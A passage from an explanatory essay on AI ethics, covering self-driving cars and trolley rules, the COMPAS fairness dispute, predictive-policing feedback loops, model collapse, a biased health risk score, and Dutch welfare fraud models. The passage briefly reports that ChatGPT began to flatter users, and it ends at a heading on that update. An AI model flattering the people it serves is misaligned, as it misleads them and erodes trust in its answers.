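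Some philosophers still give trolley cases a larger role than Keeling does. Paulo (2023) argues in *The Trolley Problem in the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that the switch and footbridge cases can guide judgements about certain car crashes by direct analogy.

### How current cars work

One of Basl's colleagues at Northeastern University, who has a computer science degree, used to think that the trolley problem was a poor guide for people but suited robots. He pictured a self-driving car as a long series of if-then branches, one of which would determine when to swerve. In 2026 he wrote that Basl had shown him he was wrong. He now holds that such a car generalises from examples and has no if-then branches, so training one is rather like forming a person's character.

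He is right that nobody can write a rule for every situation. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) calls this impractical because the number of possible driving scenarios is effectively unlimited. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) lists Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of "end-to-end" networks, which learn to turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands.

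But written rules are still in use. Waymo, whose cars have driven more than 200 million miles without a driver, also uses a learned model to propose the car's path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws and overrides it if necessary. This layer is partly built with AI, so it is more than a list of rules. A Waymo vice president told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, since a high standard is harder for newer rivals to meet.

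Research also suggests that conventional components can improve learned driving systems. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (2026) describes a system that checks each command from a learned driver against explicit traffic rules and replaces unsafe commands with the closest safe alternative, which raised task success by 15%. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) reports experiments in which textbook planners replaced the learned component that picks the car's path, and sometimes drove better.

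United Nations Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane automatically, lets a car swerve to avoid a collision only under three conditions, as Hölzer explains. Swerving must be at least as safe as braking for everyone involved, must not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake harder than it can manage, and must not cause a collision with another road user in the car's predicted path. The last condition forbids the car to swerve into one person to save several, which is the choice the bystander makes in the trolley problem.

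A company could therefore write a trolley verdict into the checking layer, as a rule that steers the car towards the smaller group when it can't avoid both. The verdict would then be in the code, but the rule would need a count of the people in each group. Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, says that current systems can't always provide one and can't reliably detect age, gender or social status. The car would also follow the rule when its sensors were wrong, so it might mistake a shadow for a crowd and swerve into a real cyclist. Hölzer concludes that cars should brake by default.

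So Basl and Behrends were right that a designer can't settle what a car does in one situation without affecting what it does in others. This is true whether the designer uses training data or a written rule, so it doesn't depend on machine learning, though the way cars learn made it easier to notice.

Current practice also makes their imagined dispute less stark. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes training the car in simulation, with rewards and penalties, on scenarios that include potential collisions. Neither programmer proposed quite this use of dangerous situations, which teaches the car to avoid crashes rather than whom to hit. A developer with such a simulator could also measure the trade-off that Basl and Behrends had to assume, by training one version of the car with trolley-like crashes and one without, and comparing the number of simulated deaths.

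### What an ethicist needs to know

Ratti thinks how much technical knowledge AI ethics requires depends on the kind of ethics. What he calls "ethics and AI" compares outputs and purposes with norms, which requires law, moral philosophy or political theory but little technical knowledge. In "ethics in AI", people try to build a norm into the system, so they need to be able to contribute to AI research or development themselves. "Ethics of AI" is about how a system and the practices around it, such as medicine or teaching, change each other. Ratti thinks this requires expertise in applied ethics, philosophy of technology and social science, and enough technical knowledge to work with specialists.

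In these terms, the voting proposal belongs to ethics in AI, because it would build a norm into the car. Many philosophers joined the discussion knowing only enough for ethics and AI, so they missed the problem with training. They lacked two fairly basic facts: developers shape a car's behaviour through data and rewards, and a change made for one situation can affect the rest. Nobody in this debate had to examine a network's weights or activations, and Basl's colleague made the mistake despite having a computer science degree. Knowing these facts helped them ask a better question, about how to design for all of a car's driving. It has not yet helped anyone forecast more accurately how many people a particular car will kill, and none of these philosophers offered such a forecast.

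A German act of 2021 supports Ratti's view that some norms require little technical knowledge. It forbids self-driving cars to weigh human lives by personal characteristics, and a lawmaker can defend that ban without knowing how to train a neural network. But the ban may not prevent unequal treatment. Hölzer points out that sensors detect small objects less reliably, which puts children at a disadvantage even if nobody has given age any weight. A tester could find this without knowing how the sensors work, by comparing detection rates for people of different sizes, but someone who does know has a reason to run that test before a child is hurt.

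Other effects don't follow from the car's design. Ratti argues that it is hard to anticipate how a technology will affect people's lives from its tasks and structure alone, and compares a bicycle in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths everywhere, with one in the Amazon forest. Roff gives the example of retailers, which may use self-driving cars for home deliveries but would have little reason to serve poor neighbourhoods that have no supermarket. The gap between rich and poor could then widen. To judge whether that will happen, one has to know what a delivery would cost and what residents can pay.

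## Mathematical models that derive social effects from how a system learns

Some researchers have derived social effects mathematically from a description of how a system learns or how people use it, whereas the philosophers in the debate on self-driving cars made no forecasts. These derivations show that an effect follows if certain assumptions are true. Much of the disagreement has been about whether the assumptions are true of a particular court, police force or AI company.

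### Risk scores in court

COMPAS is a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its maker, Northpointe, calculated a score from 1 to 10 out of 137 questions, which defendants answered or officials filled in from criminal records. Broward County in Florida used the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the county's scores for 2013 and 2014 and looked up who had faced a new charge within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives these counts, treating every score above 4 as high:

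| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, high score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, high score | 1,369 | 505 |

Among people who did not reoffend, 45% of Black defendants and 23% of White defendants had a high score. Among people who did reoffend, 28% of Black defendants and 48% of White defendants had a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe answered that a high score meant much the same for everyone. The counts support this too, since 63% of Black defendants and 59% of White defendants with a high score reoffended.

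Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved that the two kinds of equality they demanded could not go together. Her proof uses four quantities, which one can calculate for any group of defendants:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that reoffends.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high score who reoffend.
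- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who get a high score among those who don't reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who get a low score among those who do.

In a group of N people, pN reoffend and the tool correctly flags a share (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the number of false flags by the (1 − p)N people who don't reoffend gives

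FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 35% in two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, the base rate is 50%, so 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 325 of them. Since those 325 are 60% of everyone it flags, it also flags about 217 people who don't reoffend, or 43% of the other 500. In the second group, the base rate is 40%, so the tool flags 260 of the 400 people who reoffend and about 173 of the 600 who don't, or 29%. A flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups, but people who don't reoffend are about 1.5 times as likely to be flagged in the first group.

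In Broward County, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants reoffended. With different base rates, no tool short of a perfect predictor could have met both ProPublica's standard of equal error rates and Northpointe's standard of equal reliability. Chouldechova calculated that a tool that kept the PPV equal could lower the false positive rate for Black defendants to that for White defendants only by missing about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. A court could also set a different cut-off for each group. This would bring the error rates closer together, but a high score would no longer mean the same thing for everyone. She thinks separate cut-offs may be the better choice in some cases.

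So the debate moved from whether COMPAS was biased to which kind of equality matters. A defendant who would not have reoffended has good reason to care about the false positive rate, because it is her chance of wrongly getting a high score. A judge who reads the score needs it to mean the same for every defendant. Whose concern should take priority depends partly on how the court uses the score. If a high score adds 12 months to a sentence, people in the worked example who would not have reoffended serve an extra 5.2 months on average in one group and 3.5 in the other. If a high score led to a place in a job-training scheme instead, the same gap would favour the group with the higher false positive rate.

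The proof applies to any method of sorting people into high and low risk, including a judge's intuition, so it didn't require access to the model's inner workings. Northpointe gave ProPublica only the basics of its formula and kept the calculations secret, but more detail would not have changed the proof. How the tool learned matters only indirectly. If developers fit a tool to predict new arrests as accurately as possible, its scores tend to be about equally reliable in each group, and false positive rates will then be unequal wherever the base rates differ.

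The base rates are the least reliable part of the argument, because ProPublica and Northpointe both counted new charges or arrests, not new crimes. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If 60% of each group in the worked example reoffend, but police catch five in six of the reoffenders in one group and four in six in the other, the records will show base rates of 50% and 40%, a gap that comes entirely from policing. Some of the people counted as false positives did reoffend but were never caught, so the disputed error rates are wrong as well.

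Data processing errors can also make base rates wrong. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) found one that had raised the overall two-year recidivism rate in ProPublica's data from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changed the predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Patrols that follow their own records

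If policing affects the records, software that learns from those records may affect policing. PredPol, a program used by the Los Angeles police and other forces, treats crimes rather like earthquakes with aftershocks, so each recorded incident raises the predicted rate in its area for a while. The force sends officers to the areas with the highest predictions, and the incidents they record there are added to the next day's data. Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated this process for Oakland, California, and found that it could send police back to the same neighbourhoods again and again, whatever the true crime rate. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues then set out to prove why in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017).

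The model is an urn with balls of two colours, one for each of two districts, A and B. Each ball stands for a recorded incident. Every day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to that district and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. The model assumes, in the police's favour, that the officer has no prejudice and finds crime in each district at its true rate. The police aim to send patrols to each district in proportion to its share of crime.

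Even when both districts have the same crime rate, the urn settles at a random mix rather than half and half, and the starting balls determine the odds of each mix. If the urn starts with only a few balls, 70% of patrols could easily end up going to one district for good, because the officer never collects the evidence from the other district that would correct the error.

When the rates differ, the result is more extreme. Let n be the number of balls for a district and λ the chance of finding a crime there on one visit. Then, on average,

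new B records : new A records = n_B × λ_B : n_A × λ_A

If the officer has a 10% chance of finding crime in A and an 11% chance in B, and the urn holds 50 balls of each colour, about 52.4% of the next records come from B. That is B's true share of crime, and its share of patrols ought to stay at that level. But those records add more balls for B, so the officer visits B more often and finds even more crime there. The ratio of B to A among new records is always 1.1 times the ratio in the urn, so the urn can't settle at any mix of the two. Ensign and colleagues proved that in the long run all patrols go to B.

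The long-run result can take a very long time to appear, though. By a rough calculation, an urn that starts with 50 balls of each colour needs about 150,000 records before B has twice as many as A. An officer who finds a crime every nine or ten days would need some 4,000 years to collect them. The process is much faster if the gap is larger, if officers record more incidents, or if the software discards old data so that recent patrols count for more. Ensign and colleagues simulated the two Oakland areas with the most recorded incidents, assuming 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day and removing 1% of the balls after each round. The busier area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but within 1,000 simulated days it was receiving practically all of them.

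Crimes that residents report weaken the feedback loop, because people can call the police from a district without patrols. Ensign and colleagues gave reported and discovered incidents equal weight and assumed that residents, too, report crime at its true rate. Under their formula, the busier Oakland area then gets about 60% of patrols instead of the correct 56.7%, a small error. In their simulation of PredPol, however, the predictions still seemed prone to runaway feedback.

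Their correction is to count each discovery less the more often police visit the place. Suppose both districts have a 10% crime rate and the officer spends 90 days in A and 10 in B. The officer will find about nine crimes in A and one in B. The force should then discard each record from A with a probability of 90% and each record from B with a probability of 10%. On average that leaves 0.9 records from each, which correctly reflects their equal crime rates. Survey statisticians use the same idea when they give less weight to people they were more likely to sample.

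A police force could apply this correction without access to PredPol's code, because the correction changes only the input data. In the simulation, the corrected predictions fluctuated around the right value. But the correction depends on officers finding crime at its true rate. If they search people more readily in one district, discarding records in proportion to patrols will not remove that bias.

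*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examined how predictive policing affects arrests, using data from a field experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, which they could patrol when they had time. The map came from either the algorithm or one of the division's crime analysts, chosen at random, and officers didn't know which. The three divisions provided 124, 152 and 234 usable days.

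The proportions of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested did not differ significantly between days when the algorithm picked the boxes and days when analysts did. Total arrests in the divisions stayed the same or fell slightly. Inside the boxes, arrests were about twice as high on the algorithm's days, but the algorithm had picked places with more crime, and arrests per crime were no higher than in the analysts' boxes.

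This is good evidence that switching from an analyst's map to the algorithm's did not change whom officers arrested in the short run. But it doesn't test the runaway loop, mainly because the algorithm learned from burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars that victims had reported, not from arrests. In Ensign and colleagues' urn model, a force that uses only reported incidents has no such loop, so the model would have predicted the same result.

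The experiment's design also could not have revealed a feedback loop. The algorithm used the same growing set of records whichever map officers had followed the day before, and the analysts presumably did too. If patrols had distorted those records, the distortion would have affected days using the algorithm's map and days using the analysts' map equally, so comparing them would not have exposed it. To detect a loop, researchers would have to randomly assign whole districts to one kind of map, let each district build up its own records for years, and measure crime independently of the police. The Los Angeles experiment lasted between five and eight months in each division.

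Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They write that pessimism "may be warranted" if a force uses data on arrests or on crimes that officers choose whether to pursue. They also note that arrests are an imperfect measure of stops and searches, which the trial did not count. Their independence from PredPol is less clear. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015) had earlier reported the trial's effect on crime in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*. According to the R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing Part 6*, several members of that 2015 team held a financial stake in PredPol, and two members of the team also wrote the analysis of arrests.

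### Models trained on the output of models

Language models have a similar loop. Developers train them on web text, and people publish more and more model-written text online. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens when each model learns from the previous model's output, and they call the result model collapse. The models first lose rare content, and eventually their output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

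A bell curve is enough to show why. Draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Then fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make those 100 numbers most probable. Draw 100 numbers from the fitted curve, fit again, and carry on. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. Any sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one, so this comes out slightly too small, on average by a factor of (n − 1)/n, or 0.99 for 100 numbers. After 100 rounds,

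expected variance = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

so about 37% of the original variance is left.

Dividing by 99 instead of 100 removes this error, and the theorem of Shumailov and colleagues assumes this correction. The expected variance then stays at 1, but the variety disappears anyway. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and a long product of such factors usually shrinks. For example, a rise of 50% followed by a fall of 50% leaves 75% of the original variance. The variance approaches zero in nearly all runs, while a few runs with an enormous variance keep the average at 1. *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models on their own Data* (2023) shows the same effect with the standard deviation, whose expected value falls even though the expected variance does not.

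Rare content disappears first. If 1 in 500 texts mentions some local custom, a sample of 1,000 texts has about a 14% chance of omitting it, and a model that learns only from that sample can't recover it. Shumailov and colleagues point out that rare events often matter most to marginalised groups. The social effect would be a chatbot that works well for most people and gets steadily worse for those whom few texts describe.

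They also tested a real but small language model, Meta's OPT-125m. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, trained a second copy on the first one's output, and so on. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue and red tails. But when each generation also received a random 10% of the original articles, performance fell only slightly.

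That last result pointed to the assumption on which everything depends. In the bell-curve example, the researcher throws away all the old numbers after every round. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if developers keep them and add the new output to the pile. They worked with linear regression, in which a model predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. If E₁ is the error of the first model, which learned from real data, the expected error after n rounds is

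data replaced: E₁ × n

data kept: E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which is always below E₁ × π²/6 ≈ 1.64 E₁

After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times as large as after the first round if developers replace the old data, and about 1.63 times as large if they keep it. When they keep the data, each round still adds new noise, but the output of round i makes up only 1/i of the data accumulated by then, so it adds to the squared error in proportion to 1/i².

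The bell curve behaves the same way. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) proves that if all the old numbers are kept, the expected variance never falls below 1 − 2/n times the original, where n is the number of real data points at the start. This holds even if every number added later is synthetic. With 100 real data points, the expected variance stays at or above 98% of the original, compared with 37% after 100 rounds of replacing the old numbers.

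Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models on simple children's stories. The error rose from round to round when they replaced the old stories with generated ones, and stayed level or fell when they kept the old stories too. With images of faces, the error rose slowly even when they kept the old data. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to vary in details such as glasses. A limit on the average error therefore doesn't guarantee that rare features survive.

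### Which assumption fits the web

Developers don't delete their web data after training a model, so keeping the data is the more realistic assumption. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), two of whom also worked on the paper by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, argue this in *Position*. They found eight different definitions of model collapse in 28 papers, which explains some of the apparent contradictions. For example, *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can halt a model's progress. In that proof, collapse means that more data stop helping, whereas Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean that the error grows without limit, so both results can be true. Schaeffer and colleagues don't expect a catastrophe, but they expect models to lose some rare content, and they say nobody knows how much or how fast.

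Recent studies have estimated how much web text is AI-generated. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates, from more than 5 million pages, that the share containing AI-generated text rose from almost nothing before 2022 to nearly 25% by August 2026. Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) used a different detector on 490,000 English-language pages. The Next Web (2026) reports that about 10% of all pages in Pew's July 2026 sample showed signs of AI authorship, as did over a third of those published since the release of ChatGPT. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) describes a higher estimate by the firm Graphite, that about half of new articles had been AI-written since November 2024.

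The estimates disagree partly because detectors make mistakes and partly because the studies count different things. All of them suggest that people still publish a lot of new writing and that old pages remain available. These conditions are better than those Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied, in which no new human data arrived.

However, developers often can't tell which pages are synthetic. Turgeman and Tirer proved that when real and synthetic data are mixed without labels, the fitted curve still approaches the true one as long as some fixed share of each new batch is real, however small. If less than half of each batch is synthetic, the estimate of the mean improves as fast as it would with purely real data. Above half, it improves more slowly, and the improvement can become arbitrarily slow as the synthetic share grows. The synthetic share of new web pages is below half by Pew's figures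 and about half by Graphite's. A language model is far more complicated than a bell curve, so its threshold may be different.

Small experiments also suggest that the share of synthetic text in the training data matters most. In *Epidemiology of Model Collapse*, Wang (2026) trained chains of GPT-2, an old language model, on partly or wholly synthetic text, and the proportion of distinct word pairs in the output fell from 0.68 to 0.38. Mixing the output of several models helped a little when all the data were synthetic, but made no difference when only half the data were.

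Turgeman and Tirer note that generative models have kept improving dramatically, which is strong evidence against a general collapse. It is weaker evidence about rare content, because a model can improve on average while getting worse on subjects that few people write about. AI text is also unevenly spread. Pew Research Center found signs of it on about 10% of .com pages but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages, so a developer who relies on universities and public bodies gets a very different mixture of human and AI text from one who collects whatever is newest.

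Whether these derivations apply depends on facts about institutions, which cannot be found by examining a model's weights. If a police force starts to feed drug arrests into software that used to learn only from reported burglaries, the conditions of the urn model replace those of the Los Angeles trial, even though no one has changed the code. If detectives start solving more crimes in one part of a county, the base rates behind the county's risk scores change. A company that deletes its old web data to save storage loses the protection that Gerstgrasser and colleagues described. An official who knows the mathematics knows which of these facts to ask for, but only the court, the police force or the company can supply them.

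## Case studies of deployed systems in health care, welfare and chat

Institutions seldom supply such facts, but some have, and outsiders have sometimes obtained them on their own. A hospital let researchers compare a risk score with patients' medical records, two Dutch cities disclosed the models they had built to find welfare fraud, and OpenAI explained why ChatGPT had begun to flatter people. In these cases we can separate what people learned by watching a system from what they learned about its training.

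### A health score that predicted spending

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to patients with complex needs. Places are expensive, so many health systems use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the most widely used in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). At the hospital they studied, patients with scores above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically. For patients between the 55th and 97th percentiles, their own doctor considered whether to enrol them.

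The researchers had scores, insurance claims and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. They asked whether the score meant the same thing for both groups:

E[H | R, Black] = E[H | R, White]

Here R is the score, H is a measure of illness, and E is the average. The equation holds if Black and White patients with the same score are equally ill on average, but they were not. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes. Judging by clinical studies, the gap in blood pressure implies a death rate 7.6% higher, and the gap in diabetes severity implies one 30% higher.

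To estimate how many places Black patients lost because of this, the researchers replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The software did not use race. Its maker had trained it to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year, and its predictions were about as accurate for Black patients as for White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that this is because poorer patients find it harder to reach a clinic or take time off work even when they have insurance, some doctors treat Black patients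 differently, and some Black patients trust doctors less. Whatever the reasons, a model that predicts spending accurately will underestimate how ill Black patients are.

The researchers then trained three models of their own that differed only in the training label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| Training label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
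|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A hospital could defend any of these labels, yet the last one nearly doubles the Black share compared with the first. Even 26.7% is far below the 46.5% from the swapping exercise, probably in part because that exercise used patients' actual illnesses, which are not available to any model in advance.

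Doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores, and 26.9% if doctors had picked the patients with the highest predicted number of illnesses at each score. This field evidence supports the finding of Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment that human review was a weak safeguard.

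The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer kept the data and the training procedure but replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

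The medical records showed the harm, and even someone who knew nothing about the label could have seen it there. So far this supports O'Neil's preference for complete records over explanations. But the manufacturer needed to know the label to work out what to change. The label also explains why an auditor who made the ordinary check, comparing predicted costs with actual costs, would have found the software fair.

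Researchers had known for at least two decades that Americans spend less on care for Black patients than for other patients with the same needs. Anyone who knew this and knew that the algorithm's label was cost could have predicted the direction of the bias, though not its size, without seeing the model's weights. The industry kept predicting costs, and the Society of Actuaries used cost to judge the accuracy of ten leading models. In Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, Obermeyer explained that cost is attractive because it is available in many datasets and needs no cleaning.

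### Rotterdam's fraud model

In Rotterdam, investigators had almost the opposite materials: nearly everything about the model, but no record of whether it had been right about anyone.

The city pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. Between 2017 and 2021 it ranked them with a model, first built with the consulting firm Accenture, that estimated each person's risk of breaking the rules. Each year it investigated, on average, the 1,000 or so people with the highest scores. Investigators checked some people's bank statements and visited others at home, where they reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

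The newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine WIRED contacted dozens of cities about such systems, and only Rotterdam agreed to share its model. In *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, Braun, Constantaras and colleagues describe almost two years of requests and negotiations. The city handed over the code, a list of 315 variables and eventually the model itself. It refused to release the training data and sent charts instead, but the charts' source code turned out to contain the real data.

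The journalists first ran the model on the people in those data and looked at who scored in the top 10%. People who had not passed the city's Dutch language requirement were almost twice as likely to be in that group as people who had. Parents appeared there about 1.7 times as often as expected from their share of the data. This kind of finding requires only a list of scores and personal details, not the model itself. Rotterdam had found similar imbalances in its own tests.

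A list of scores can't show whether parenthood itself raises a score or is only correlated with something else that does. To test this counterfactually, the journalists scored one copy of the whole dataset in which everyone was a parent and another in which everyone was childless. With only this change, parents of one child exceeded their expected share of the top 10% by just 9%, so most of the original gap came from other things that parents tend to have in common. Women's scores were on average 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only gender produced a gap of almost 0.02, so other differences between women and men had offset about half of the effect of gender.

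Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) describes how WIRED combined several such changes for one imaginary person. A typical 30-year-old man ranked 16,815th on a list of 30,000, where a higher number means more risk. Changing the man to a woman added 4,542 to the rank, two children added 2,134, the end of a long relationship added 3,267, and trouble paying bills added 1,959. The final rank was 28,717, and anyone above 27,000 was at risk of an investigation.

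These tests require running the model on new inputs, but not reading it. Reading it would have been hard because it consists of 500 decision trees. In each tree, up to nine yes-or-no questions about a person lead to a number, and the person's score is the sum of the 500 numbers. The questions in a tree can differ for a man and a woman, so the same trait can raise one person's score and lower another's.

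The journalists also learned things from the code and training data that they could hardly have learned from the outputs. The system recorded any caseworker's comment about a person as a 1 and an empty comment field as a 0, so "shows desire to achieve results" counted the same as its opposite. The training labels did not distinguish honest mistakes on a form from deliberate fraud. The data came from 12,707 earlier investigations, some of which had started with anonymous tips or with checks on one type of person, such as all men in a postcode. Only 52 of the people investigated were under 27, although a representative sample would have included about 880. Age was nevertheless the most important variable in the model, and being young raised a person's score. Testing the outputs would have revealed the penalty for young people, but not that it was based on data about so few of them.

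So knowing how the model worked gave the journalists good reasons to distrust its scores, but they couldn't tell how many people the city had wrongly investigated, because Rotterdam refused to disclose which people in the data had broken the rules. Without that information, they couldn't calculate either of the error rates that ProPublica had compared for COMPAS, or check whether young people or parents broke the rules more often. The city's own evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection. Random checks found an irregularity in about 21% of cases, so the model would have found irregularities in roughly 32%. That is better than chance, although Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the city's performance graph for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing".

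Part of the problem was foreseeable from the list of variables. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, note that Rotterdam's audit office warned in 2021 that low literacy could act as a stand-in for ethnic origin. The same year, a city councillor, Richard Moti, insisted that there was "no bias in both the input and output". The city suspended the model in late 2021, after changing its variables four times. It agreed to give the journalists the model the following year, so they were explaining a system that was no longer in use.

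El Aazani and colleagues report an expert committee's view that a city can't meet its duty to explain its decisions if it uses a model as complex as Rotterdam's. By then Amsterdam had tried a model that people could read.

### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam's Smart Check model selected which new welfare applications an investigator should examine. The city hoped for fewer investigations, with a larger share of them justified. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes the project, which Lighthouse Reports investigated with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. In a 2023 pilot, the city ran almost 1,600 real applications through the model. Investigations increased, and the model was no better than caseworkers at finding the applications that needed investigation. It wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men,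 and Dutch citizens more often than foreigners. The city ended the project in November 2023, after spending roughly €500,000 on it, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte.

The city's project summary on openresearch.amsterdam gives a more favorable account of the model. It reports that Smart Check seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. It is hard to tell which account is right about performance because, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model had fully replaced the old screening during the pilot, so the two could not be compared directly.

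The city's caution on bias is reasonable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. If the rate for women were 22% higher, it would have wrongly flagged about 98 of them. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six, so a pilot of this size can prove little about a moderate difference.

Few public bodies have known as much about their own model as the city knew about Smart Check. It was an "explainable boosting machine", which mostly adds up a separate contribution from each characteristic. Anyone can therefore see how much a given characteristic, such as an applicant's assets, raised the score. The model used 15 characteristics, including earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations.

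Before the pilot, the city tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the ones it flagged without any consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the original model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
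| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on foreigners by the first three measures and harder on Dutch applicants by the last, a conflict that Chouldechova had proved unavoidable. Amsterdam chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The city also tested its own caseworkers, which hardly any institution does, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch people and women more often.

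The city then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved an investigation, it gave less weight to cases involving people with a non-Western nationality and more to cases involving people with a Western nationality. It did the reverse for the remaining cases. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared in the next test, but the gap between full-time parents and everyone else grew.

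Because the model could be read, a council of welfare recipients and their advocates was able to object to certain variables, such as age, and the city removed them. But being able to read the model did not help the team foresee the results of the pilot. *Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, contains a forecast by people who had complete access to the model. They expected it to judge applications better than staff did, and to treat groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics. According to Lighthouse Reports' figures, the model did not judge applications better, and the city could not confirm that it treated groups more equally.

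Anyone who knew the training data could have predicted the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. A model trained on such data will overestimate how many people warrant investigation. The city could have raised the cut-off score of 0.56, which Lighthouse Reports concludes was too low.

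Nobody has explained why the bias changed direction. A readable model shows how assets or addresses affect the score, but whether women get more false flags than men also depends on how these differ between the women and men who apply that summer. No one can tell that from the model, especially when gender isn't one of its inputs.

The best warning came from Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally. He wrote to officials that reweighting might reduce the overall bias against migrants but still leave the model unfair to, for example, migrant women. He did not predict the reversal, but he came closer than the team did. He needed to know what reweighting does to make this argument, but he didn't need to examine the finished model. After the pilot, the city went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose biases it had measured.

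### The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

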